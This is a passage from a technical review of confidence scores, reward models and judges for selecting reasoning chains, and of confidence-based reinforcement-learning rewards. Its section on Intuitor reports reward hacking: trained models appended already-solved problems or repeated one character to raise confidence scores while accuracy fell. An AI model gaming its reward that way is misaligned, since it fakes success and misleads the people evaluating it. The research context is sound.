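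The largest gain is also hard to attribute to a tiebreaker. With Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, the depth term raised accuracy from 62.2% to 76.9%, but Power-SMC reached 76.1% without it. Much of the gain may come from differences in how well the samplers explore. The method also needs access to the model's internal layers, so it works only with open-weight models.

### Losing variety before the answer is known

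Repeatedly resampling in favor of low entropy can compound a small advantage until nearly all chains follow the same approach. Suppose half of 16 partial chains follow a correct approach and half a mistaken one, and the mistaken chains have slightly lower entropy, so each gets 1.5 times the weight of a correct one. In a weighted vote among finished chains, the mistaken approach would get 60% of the weight. If the same advantage persists through ten resamplings, the ratio of mistaken to correct chains grows to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and on average fewer than one of the 16 chains would still follow the correct approach. In Giannone and colleagues' timing analysis, a problem took 64 steps on average, or about 14 resamplings at the rate they used.

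The same growth helps when the model is more confident in the correct approach, and the gains on AIME suggest that this happens often enough to be useful. But some models are more confident in their wrong chains, as Iwase and colleagues found with Ministral3-14B, and a filter would then make more copies of those chains. Once the last chain with the correct approach is gone, the filter can't copy it and a later vote can't recover it. Discarding chains after they finish is less risky because the program can still count the rejected chains under another rule.

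Copies also make agreement look stronger than it is. Giannone and colleagues report one run with eight chains on an AIME 2024 problem whose answer is 902. Two chains gave 902 and six gave 1022. The two correct chains were identical, and so were five of the six wrong ones, so the run produced only three different chains. A majority vote would return 1022 by six to two, counting one chain five times. This run used a variant of the filter that gives the model a hint and weights chains by how closely they follow it, but the copying works the same way.

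Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that a brief drop in entropy could make the whole set of chains collapse onto a flawed path. Resampling only when the weights become very uneven slows this loss of diversity, as does keeping groups of chains apart. In Ghasemabadi and colleagues' tests, with the total fixed at 32 paths, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 58.9% with 16 trees of two candidates each to 47.0% with eight trees of four and 44.0% with four trees of eight. Larger trees provide more candidates to compare by confidence but leave fewer independent attempts.

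Novelty helped less in the same tests. Removing the novelty term lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 57.5%, a drop of less than half a problem, and doubling its weight lowered accuracy to 51.9%. Depth-entropy guided sampling, a different approach, can rewrite a chain from any earlier point, so it can undo an early mistake. But it still compares the rewrite's probability with the original's, so a mistake to which the model gives a very high probability will usually remain.

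## Confidence scores compared with trained reward models

A confidence score that is more accurate than a single chain, or even a majority vote, may still be a poor replacement for a trained reward model. To replace one, it has to find correct answers in the same set of chains about as often as the reward model does, and its accuracy should keep rising as the set grows. It should also work on the tasks for which a developer would otherwise train a reward model, and cost less overall, counting labels, training and the computation for each chain.

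Reward models differ greatly in strength, so a confidence score that beats one may lose to another. The process reward models in the following tests, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two sizes of ReasonFlux-PRM, all date from 2025. A stronger current model could beat confidence scores by a wider margin.

### Ranking chains by the entropy of their last tokens

Alongside their particle filter, Giannone and colleagues propose a confidence score for finished chains. It measures token entropy near the end of each chain, where the model reaches its conclusion, and the program returns the chain with the lowest value. With 16 or more chains, the program first rules out the shortest 5% and the longest 5%. It then uses the whole set to decide how many final tokens, t, to examine:

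t = √(average length) / (average token entropy).

If the chains average 10,000 tokens with an entropy of 0.25 nats, the tail length t is √10,000 / 0.25 = 400 tokens. With an average entropy of 0.5, t falls to 200. The square root reflects an assumption that the concluding part grows more slowly than the whole chain. Dividing by entropy shortens the tail when the model is uncertain, which leaves out more of the scattered spikes. The program also keeps t between 64 and 2,048. The paper's equation starts the tail at token t, which would include nearly the whole chain, but the published code counts t tokens back from the end.

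A chain's score is the median entropy of these last tokens. If 240 of 400 tokens have an entropy of 0.001 and the other 160 have 1.5, the mean is 0.60 but the median is 0.001. The score therefore measures how predictable the ordinary tokens are, not the uncertain stretches that DeepConf's lowest-window score measures.

The exact formula for t matters little. Over seven benchmarks, average accuracy was 44.0% with the full formula, 44.2% with a tail of √(average length) tokens, and 43.4% with a fixed tail of 2,048 tokens. The score also doesn't depend on the answer itself. When Giannone and colleagues removed the final boxed answer from every chain before scoring, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.0% to 48.1%.

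The table shows results for 32 chains per question from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The tail-entropy column uses the same rule on every benchmark, while the self-certainty and DeepConf results use whichever version of each method did best on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Tail entropy | Self-certainty | DeepConf | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.5% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 72.7% | 87.5% |
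| AIME 2025 | 45.3% | 60.8% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 51.7% | 70.7% | 83.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 30.2% | 30.8% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 30.7% | 56.7% |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 25.5% | 52.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.3% | 44.1% | 47.7% | – | – | 79.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, 100 problems | 19.0% | 18.2% | 21.5% | – | – | 35.0% |

Tail entropy and self-certainty were almost equally accurate. In their own comparison with these methods, Giannone and colleagues also chose the most accurate version of tail entropy for each benchmark, which raised its accuracy to 74.2% on AIME 2024 and 64.2% on AIME 2026. A user would need an answer key to make that choice.

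The majority vote and DeepConf, which also votes, won clearly on AIME and lost on HMMT. Giannone and colleagues attribute the difference to HMMT's difficulty, which makes correct answers too rare to form a strong group. The way their vote matches answers may also contribute. It compares them as raw text, which works for AIME's whole numbers, but HMMT answers are often fractions or roots that can be written in several ways. If the vote counts different forms of the correct answer separately, that answer is much less likely to win.

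Tail entropy's lead on HMMT also didn't hold with another model, Gemma-4-E2B. On HMMT 2026, tail entropy reached 21.2%, compared with 33.3% for the vote and 21.6% for a single chain. On LiveCodeBench, where voting on raw text is useless, tail entropy scored 25.0% with Gemma, compared with 19.6% for a single chain.

Sampling more chains barely improved accuracy with tail entropy. Averaged over the seven benchmarks and weighted by their size, accuracy was 40.6% with 8 chains and 40.8% with 128, while coverage rose from 58.1% to 73.2%. The selection gap therefore grew from 17.5 to 32.4 points. Accuracy changed more on some individual benchmarks, rising from 33.8% to 40.0% on HMMT 2025 and falling from 22.4% to 20.0% on LiveCodeBench.

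Both rules failed on the AIME 2024 problem whose answer is 902, the one from the earlier example of copied chains. Only one of the 32 chains solved it. Eleven chains answered 2, so the vote returned 2. The chain with the lowest tail entropy answered 252, and the correct chain had the eleventh lowest.

Larger samples did help in an engineering task where sampled answers don't match one another and there is no established reward model. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs to draw mechanical parts in three dimensions from images. Giannone and colleagues measured the overlap between the drawn part and the real one, from 0 to 1. A random program averaged about 0.39. The program with the lowest tail entropy scored 0.41 when chosen from 8 samples and 0.47 when chosen from 128. The best of the 128 scored 0.88, so choosing by tail entropy missed most of the possible gain.

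### The same chains with a reward model

In their appendix, Giannone and colleagues compare tail entropy with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They gave the model the last 2,048 tokens of each chain as a single step and used its output as an outcome score. This may understate the model's ability, because its developers trained it to grade separate steps.

In one test the reward model picks a single chain, and in another it weights the votes. A combined method keeps the 16 chains with the lowest tail entropy and takes a vote among them, weighted by the reward model. The setup is otherwise the same as before, though some figures differ slightly between the two sets of runs.

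| Rule, 32 chains | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 45.3% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 42.3% | 18.9% |
| Lowest tail entropy | 52.5% | 52.5% | 34.2% | 46.3% | 22.0% |
| Highest reward score | 51.7% | 59.2% | 36.7% | 47.2% | 14.8% |
| Majority vote | 60.8% | 65.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.0% |
| Vote weighted by tail entropy | 59.2% | 67.5% | 30.8% | 44.2% | 19.2% |
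| Vote weighted by reward score | 60.8% | 68.3% | 36.7% | 47.9% | 18.5% |
| Combined method | 61.7% | 68.3% | 39.2% | 46.8% | 20.0% |

When each score was used to pick a single chain, the reward model averaged 49.2% accuracy on the three mathematics competitions and tail entropy averaged 46.4%, a difference of less than one problem on a 30-problem test. A plain majority vote was more accurate than either, at 52.5%, so someone who needs a numerical answer would gain more by voting than by switching from tail entropy to this reward model.

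The reward model was more useful for weighting votes. Its weights raised the average for the three competitions to 55.3%, while weights based on tail entropy left it at 52.5%. Much of the failure comes from the formula, which gives each chain a weight of exp(−H), where H is its tail entropy. On the AIME 2024 problem with the answer 902, H ranged from 0.0002 to 0.30, so the weights ranged only from 1.00 to 0.74. Weights that similar rarely change the result of a vote. A formula that spread the weights further apart, as the temperature does in confidence-informed self-consistency, might have done better.

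The two scores also complemented each other somewhat. The combined method averaged 56.4% on these competitions, about one point more than the reward-weighted vote alone. Keeping four chains instead of 16 removed the benefit and lowered accuracy on AIME 2026 to 59.2%.

On LiveCodeBench, the chains that the mathematical reward model ranked first were correct 14.8% of the time, less often than randomly chosen chains. Choosing by tail entropy, which required no training on mathematics or code, was about three points more accurate than choosing at random.

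### A small network trained on the model's own state

Shyamal and colleagues are less optimistic about confidence scores for code. They tested five measures of the ten most likely tokens, including token confidence, entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities. They also tried averaging token confidence over the whole chain, its last 2,048 tokens or its least confident windows. Most scores did about as well as random choice, and none was consistently the best. This doesn't necessarily contradict the LiveCodeBench result of Giannone and colleagues, since a gain of three points is small compared with the 16 that perfect selection would have brought.

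The alternative, SCATR, uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. It takes the state of the chain's last token at the second-to-last layer, which has 2,880 numbers for GPT-OSS-20B. The output probabilities at that position describe only the possible next tokens, but the hidden state can also retain information about the text so far, including clues to whether the reasoning worked.

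A small network with two to seven million parameters turns this list into an estimated probability, f, that the chain is correct. To train it, the researchers sampled 16 chains per problem and labelled them correct or incorrect using unit tests or an answer key. They used the same loss as the early verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, but multiplied the loss on correct chains by the ratio of incorrect to correct chains. If 80% of the chains are wrong, each correct chain counts four times as much as each incorrect one, which keeps the network from predicting failure every time.

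They trained the network on one benchmark and tested it on another in the same subject. The code benchmarks were HumanEval, which has 164 short programming tasks, and a 1,000-problem subset of KodCode. The mathematics benchmarks were MATH-500 and AIME. They compared SCATR with the best confidence score for each test and with ReasonFlux-PRM-1.5B, a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows seven of the 14 results.

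| Model and benchmark, 16 chains | Best confidence score | ReasonFlux-PRM-1.5B | SCATR | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME | 33.3% | 37.8% | 42.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 52.2% | 41.1% | 48.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 93.3% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, KodCode | 83.8% | 82.5% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B, KodCode | 27.0% | 29.3% | 33.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 56.1% | 60.4% | 59.3% | 87.4% |
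| Qwen3-30B-A3B, KodCode | 87.0% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 93.7% |

SCATR beat the best confidence score in all eight coding comparisons, by up to 6.1 points. In mathematics it gained up to 9.1 points but did worse in two of the six comparisons, both on AIME, for which it was trained on the easier MATH-500.

Confidence scores do better in the full results than the headline gains suggest. The best confidence score beat ReasonFlux-PRM-1.5B in seven of the 14 tests, and their average accuracies were almost identical, at 69.7% and 69.6%. SCATR averaged 72.1%, and coverage averaged 86.0%. However, the comparison unfairly favors confidence, because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the results.

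This reward model is also small, so matching it is a modest achievement. On reasoning chains from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the 7-billion-parameter version of ReasonFlux chose the correct answer for 85.7% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 80.4% for SCATR and 79.2% for the small version. It also scored higher than SCATR on AIME 2024 (24.4% to 18.5%) and AIME 2025 (23.3% to 21.6%). ReasonFlux was trained on 114,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for SCATR in this test.

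SCATR can do worse than an ordinary confidence score if it is trained on too few labels. The researchers trained it for GPT-OSS-20B on parts of HumanEval and tested it on KodCode. Trained on about 16 problems (10% of the set), it reached 78.8%, five points below the best confidence score's result. Trained on about 41 (a quarter of the set), it reached 84.7% and did better than that confidence score. Someone with a few dozen labelled problems and access to the model's hidden states may therefore do better by training a small scorer than by using a confidence score. However, each answering model needs its own scorer, and companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide hidden states.

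Networks that read several layers, the last ten tokens or chosen positions in a program had about the same accuracy as networks that read one token at one layer, and none was consistently better.

### Scoring all the chains together

Apart from the votes, every score so far rates each chain separately. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a network, the multi-sequence verifier, to process all the chains for a question together. It takes the hidden states of the final-answer tokens from every chain and passes them through one transformer layer, the building block of a language model.

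In such a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token's representation draw on those of other tokens. The verifier combines three patterns of attention: over all the chains, over only the token's own chain, and over only the chains with the same answer. It also receives the share of chains that gave each answer, and it outputs an estimated probability that each answer is correct. The verifier can therefore learn how much agreement should count, whereas a majority vote fixes this in advance.

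Kim and colleagues trained it on 224 labelled problems, each with 64 chains generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored complete chains, and with a probe, a two-layer network that reads the hidden state of one answer token, much like SCATR. They also compared it with GenSelect, which prompts a language model to read the candidates and choose one. For this they used the same model that had generated the chains.

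| Rule, 16 chains | MATH | AMC 12 | AIME, 1983–2024 | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 67.6% | 39.7% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Majority vote | 72.1% | 44.8% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| GenSelect | 72.4% | 45.5% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Probe | 73.5% | 52.0% | 44.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, highest score | 73.8% | 52.8% | 44.8% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, weighted vote | 72.7% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 28.8% |
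| Multi-sequence verifier | 74.7% | 54.0% | 46.2% | 32.0% |

The probe scored within one point of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, thousands of times its size, on every benchmark in the table. This agrees with SCATR's results and extends them to a reward model of that size, although this one was trained for mathematics in general and not for the language model's chains.

The multi-sequence verifier gained more from a larger sample than the reward model did. On the 134 problems from AMC 12, increasing the sample from 16 to 64 chains raised the verifier's accuracy from 54.0% to 58.7% and the reward model's from 52.8% to 55.2%. With only four chains, the verifier had no advantage over the simpler scorers.

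The researchers included one confidence baseline, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer tokens. They report its AUROC but not how often it picked the right chain. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the baseline's AUROC was 0.781, compared with 0.883 for the reward model and 0.884 for the probe. These AUROCs pool all questions, so they may overstate how well each method separates right from wrong chains for the same question.

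The gap nearly vanished when Kim and colleagues used the scores to weight votes among 16 chains. The AUROC was 0.840 for an unweighted vote, 0.846 with answer-token probability as the weight, and 0.852 with the reward model's score. Agreement between chains affected the result more than the difference in quality between the two scores did.

Voting lowered the reward model's accuracy in these tests but raised it on AIME in the tests by Giannone and colleagues, probably because the problems were not equally hard for each model. The Qwen3-4B chains were right 45% to 50% of the time on AIME 2025 and 2026, so correct answers formed large groups. The 1.5B model's chains were right only 27.5% of the time on AIME, and wrong answers often had more votes. In one Omni-MATH example, the probe gave its highest score to the only correct chain out of 16, but weighted voting chose a wrong answer because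 the correct one had a single vote. On HMMT 2025, where the Qwen3-4B chains were right 30% of the time, picking and voting with the reward model gave the same accuracy.

Faulty answer matching did little harm to the multi-sequence verifier's accuracy. Kim and colleagues replaced the program that decides whether two answers are equal with random decisions, and retrained the verifier with them. On Omni-MATH with 64 chains, the verifier's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 33.6%, while the accuracy of a vote weighted by the probe fell from 32.1% to 24.6%, about that of a single chain.

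### A second language model as the judge

GenSelect did poorly with a small model as its judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that a stronger judge can help even when the answering model is already good. The tests used general-purpose language models, without further training, to judge entire runs by software agents.

The judge reads the task and two runs, and grades each run on a 20-level scale. The program doesn't keep only the grade that the judge writes. It takes the probability of every possible grade and computes the average:

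score = Σ P(grade) × (value of the grade).

If the judge gives grade 15 a probability of 0.6 and grade 16 a probability of 0.4, the score is 15.4. Another run might get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for a score of 15.2. An ordinary judge would have given both runs a 15. This method uses the same kind of information as P(True), but the probabilities come from a separate model and cover more than two verdicts.

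In one example, Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query 100 times. When the model wrote a grade from 1 to 5, it gave both attempts the same grade 88 times. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, removed the ties and ranked the correct attempt higher in 69 of the 100 comparisons. Using 20 grade levels instead of 5 raised this to 77. Across 200 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the finer scale raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 73.1% to 77.5%.

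The full method repeats each comparison eight times under each of three criteria, then ranks the runs in a tournament. On Terminal-Bench V2, with five runs per task from GPT-5.5, it raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while coverage was 92.1%. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated medical records, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose among three runs, each from a different model, and reached 78.2%, which is 1.4 points above the 76.8% that the best of the three models solved alone.

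Kwok and colleagues report no comparison with the answering model's own token confidence in these agent tests. Their closest comparison is in robotics, where a scorer picks which of two videos shows more progress on a task. TOPReward, which uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "true", ranked 74.7% of 500 pairs correctly. Two reward models trained on robot data, Robometer-4B and RoboReward-8B, ranked 78.8% and 81.4% correctly. Averaged grades from a Qwen 3.6 model without additional training reached 87.4%.

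Because TOPReward has the model judge a robot's actions and not its own text, it isn't a confidence score in the usual sense, but the comparison still matters for P(True). Kwok and colleagues report that TOPReward's probability often rises to 1.0 early in a video and then can't register further progress. A finer scale and repeated grading avoided much of this problem without labels.

This approach also works with closed models, because only the judge has to return log-probabilities. Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround for judges that return none.

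### What the scores cost

Tail entropy takes almost no extra computation once the chains exist. Giannone and colleagues generated 32 chains with Qwen3-4B on one H100 GPU, averaging 6,000 tokens per chain, in 67 seconds. The total was still 67 seconds when they included the ranking. The score needs only the ten most likely tokens at each position, and a CPU computes it in microseconds.

SCATR is nearly as fast. Shyamal and colleagues measured about 0.2 milliseconds per chain, compared with 25 to 137 milliseconds for ReasonFlux-PRM-1.5B on code and 119 to 189 on mathematics. SCATR is up to about a thousand times faster than this small reward model, but the time saved can be small compared with the time needed to write the chains. At 119 to 189 milliseconds each, the reward model would score 32 chains in four to six seconds. This is less than a tenth of the 67 seconds that Qwen3-4B needed to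 write its chains, although the measurements come from different machines. The memory for a second model may be a bigger obstacle, since 7 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes.

A reward model takes a lot of computation when it has to grade answers repeatedly while the language model is still writing. Kim and colleagues tested this by asking for a provisional answer every time the language model wrote "Wait", which happened about once every 200 tokens on AIME. The table gives the time for 64 parallel chains on one A6000 graphics processor, with no early stopping.

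| Scorer | Scoring time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.01 s | 136 s |
| Multi-sequence verifier | 23 s | 159 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 119 s | 254 s |

In this case, the reward model took almost as long to score the answers as the language model took to generate them. Computing a confidence score would not add a comparable delay. On MATH, the multi-sequence verifier matched the best accuracy of the other scorers with less than half the tokens, because it could stop the reasoning chains earlier.

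Judges that write out their reasoning are slower still. GenSelect took about 130 seconds to compare 16 finished chains, while the multi-sequence verifier took 0.006 seconds. In the method of Kwok and colleagues, the first round compares as many pairs as there are runs and judges each pair on every criterion in every repetition. With five runs, three criteria and eight repetitions, that round takes 120 judgments, each of which requires reading two complete runs. This may be worthwhile for an agent that works for an hour on a software problem, but it would be wasteful for a short mathematics question.

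A trained scorer requires labeled data as well as computation for each chain. SCATR's network trains in a few minutes, but someone first has to collect problems with answer keys or tests, sample 16 chains for each, and repeat this for every new answering model. For medical advice or engineering designs, labeling may require an expert or a slow simulation. In the engineering task that Giannone and colleagues studied, running the drawing software to check the results took up to 40% of the total time. Confidence scores need no labels, so they can be used in these fields from the first question.

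### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

A trained scorer can lose its advantage when the task changes. Shyamal and colleagues measured this by using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, to retrain each answering model as a judge of its own chains. They trained some judges on code and others on mathematics, then tested all of them on code.

| Model and benchmark | Judge trained on code | Judge trained on AIME | Best confidence score |
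|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 63.5% | 49.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, KodCode | 68.3% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 37.7% | 35.6% | 31.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, KodCode | 32.7% | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HumanEval | 92.3% | 91.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, KodCode | 85.2% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

The judges trained on code beat the best confidence score in all six tests. The judges trained on AIME beat it only with OLMo, and for Qwen3-1.7B they scored well below it. The Qwen figures varied by 9 to 20 points between repetitions, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The pattern matches the result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which chose worse than random on LiveCodeBench.

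Confidence scores don't have this weakness, because they aren't trained on a particular subject. They can still fail on a new task, for example when the model is more confident in its wrong reasoning chains than in its correct ones, and a user without labels would have no warning. But they can be tried without first collecting new data.

Shyamal and colleagues suggest using a scorer that needs little compute for routine questions and a large reward model for difficult ones. This requires identifying the difficult questions, and confidence may be better suited to that than to choosing chains. Giannone and colleagues use average entropy to decide when to run their particle filter, and this measure identified difficult questions with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.95 across five mathematics competitions.

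Four AIME 2024 problems counted as hard, meaning at most two of 32 chains were correct. Three had no correct chain to select, and the fourth had one. For problems like these, extra computation may be better used to generate different chains than to score the existing ones.

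## Training a model to raise its own confidence

A confidence score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring chains more likely. This is a much harder test of the score than selection, because the score has to keep tracking correctness after the model has adapted to it. Best-of-N can multiply a chain's probability by at most N, so best-of-64 returns a one-in-a-million chain at most 64 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If each update makes a kind of chain 10% more likely, a hundred updates raise its probability from one in a million to more than one in a hundred. Chains that score well without being correct can therefore come to make up most of the model's output.

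### Rewarding low entropy or high self-certainty

Two methods from May 2025, RENT and Intuitor, use confidence as the only reward. Both rely on an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several chains for one question, and the program compares each chain's reward u with the rest of the group:

A(i) = (u(i) − mean of u) / standard deviation of u.

It then makes the tokens of chains with a positive A more likely and those of chains with a negative A less likely. Rewards of 16, 17, 17 and 18 give A values of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 16.99, 17, 17 and 17.01 give the same values, so a tiny difference in confidence can have as much effect as a large one.

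RENT's reward is the negative average token entropy of the chain. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it with five models on five benchmarks. They didn't use the correct answers in training, but they trained and tested on the same questions for every benchmark except GSM8K. They also trained models that were rewarded only for putting the answer in the required format.

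| Model and benchmark | Before training | Format reward only | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 0.0% | 28.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 65.2% | 74.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 13.9% | 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GPQA | 23.9% | 26.9% | 24.9% |

RENT beat the format reward in 21 of 25 combinations, but its median lead was only 1.8 points. Some of the largest gains, such as Mistral's on GSM8K, came almost entirely from learning the format.

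Intuitor uses self-certainty instead of entropy. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with it on MATH's 7,500 training problems and compared the results with GRPO training that rewarded correct answers. For the two smaller Qwen models, they sampled seven chains per problem and applied a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

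| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH-500 | 67.4% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 43.6% | 49.4% | 47.6% |

In mathematics, training a model to raise its self-certainty worked about as well as rewarding it for correct answers. On programming problems, training on self-certainty had an advantage, but this depended on the penalty. Without the penalty, the 3B model scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, lower than before training.

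The control experiments show how easily a model can exploit these rewards. When a frozen copy of the original model computed self-certainty, the trained model began appending a second, already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Computing the score with the current model prevented this exploit. An entropy reward made Qwen2.5-1.5B repeat a single character for every question, and random rewards severely degraded Qwen2.5-3B. Even with self-certainty, the original settings failed for the 7-billion-parameter model, which went on to unrelated problems after solving the given one. Zhao and colleagues fixed this with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more chains per problem.

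The Intuitor paper reports that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect answers on MATH-500 better after Intuitor training than after training that rewarded correct answers, but this comparison pools the answers to all questions.

### Using the majority answer as the label

Another reward is based on a majority vote, so it needs no token probabilities. The model answers a question several times. Each chain that reaches the majority answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and called it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it can train a model on the questions it has to answer.

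Prabhudesai and colleagues compared TTRL and RENT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two methods scored within three points of each other on four benchmarks, but on AIME, RENT scored 27.0% and TTRL 17.2%, a difference of about three problems.

In *SPINE*, Wu, George and colleagues (2025) describe TTRL runs in which agreement kept rising while responses became shorter and accuracy eventually fell. They argue that most tokens in a chain continue a decision already made, and that training should update the model only on the few high-entropy tokens where the reasoning could branch. For each chain, they build a histogram of token entropies, choose the cut-off that best separates a low group from a high one, and use only the tokens above it in the update.

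A second rule penalizes the entropy of these branching tokens when it falls outside a band, so that the model neither settles on one branch too early nor becomes more random. The top of the band is the tokens' median entropy, and the bottom is one robust standard deviation lower, calculated as 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. If the median is 1.2 nats and the median distance is 0.2, the band runs from 0.90 to 1.20 nats.

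| Model and benchmark | Before training | Majority vote | TTRL | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 30.2% | 45.4% | 66.4% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 71.6% | 66.1% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.8% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 9.1% | 8.8% | 29.9% | 35.6% |

SPINE beat TTRL on every benchmark, by about five points on average for each of these two models. The gains over the untrained model are harder to interpret. Its 9% score on GPQA is far below chance, which suggests that many of its answers were unreadable and that part of the improvement is better formatting.

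### Sharpening

All these rewards favor what the model already tends to do. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work this out for the majority reward. If the model gives the majority answer with probability p, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the best possible response to the reward has

new p = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

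Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. This process is called sharpening, and if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and gives only one wrong answer to each. Full sharpening raises accuracy on the first to 100% and lowers it on the second to 0%. In a set of 100 questions, 70 like the first and 30 like the second, average accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. With the proportions reversed, it falls from 46% to 30%. Accuracy after full sharpening equals the share of questions on which the original model's most common answer was right. A majority vote among many of the original model's chains would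 have reached the same accuracy without the training.

Before training, a large sample would contain at least one correct chain for each of the 100 questions. After training, all the chains for a question agree, so coverage equals pass@1. The selection gap closes only because the correct minority chains have disappeared, and no selector can recover them.

The argument assumes that the majority answer stays the same from one update to the next. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a sample of only eight chains has a wrong majority 17% of the time, so an update can occasionally push the model toward a wrong answer by chance.

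To observe sharpening directly, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of the problems, the model became more certain, but whether its answer was right or wrong didn't change. On two, the answer changed from wrong to right, and on one it changed from right to wrong.

Training on many questions together can achieve results that sharpening the model's answers to each question separately could not. Trained with TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a pass@1 of 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 chains from the original model. For the 1.5B model, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%.

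This is likely because an update for one question also changes the answers to others. In another experiment, training on six problems where the highest-scoring chain was usually wrong still corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training set. He and colleagues conclude from the AIME results that the trained model can solve more problems than before. But beating the vote doesn't establish that, because the original model may already have solved those problems in a minority of its chains.

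### Gains that reverse

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how long the gains last. They trained models on MATH with self-certainty as the reward and measured accuracy on MATH-500 every 20 updates.

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
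| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Two models improved briefly and then fell below their starting points, and the instruction-tuned model got worse from the beginning. Only the math model was still improving after 80 updates. Training Qwen2.5-3B with either of two entropy rewards broke down completely within 40 updates.

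The early gain of Qwen2.5-3B was almost entirely formatting. At the start, 291 of its answers were right, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 updates, 289 were right and only one of those was badly formatted. After 40 updates, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The paper gives this total as 235, but its separate counts add up to 261, so it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

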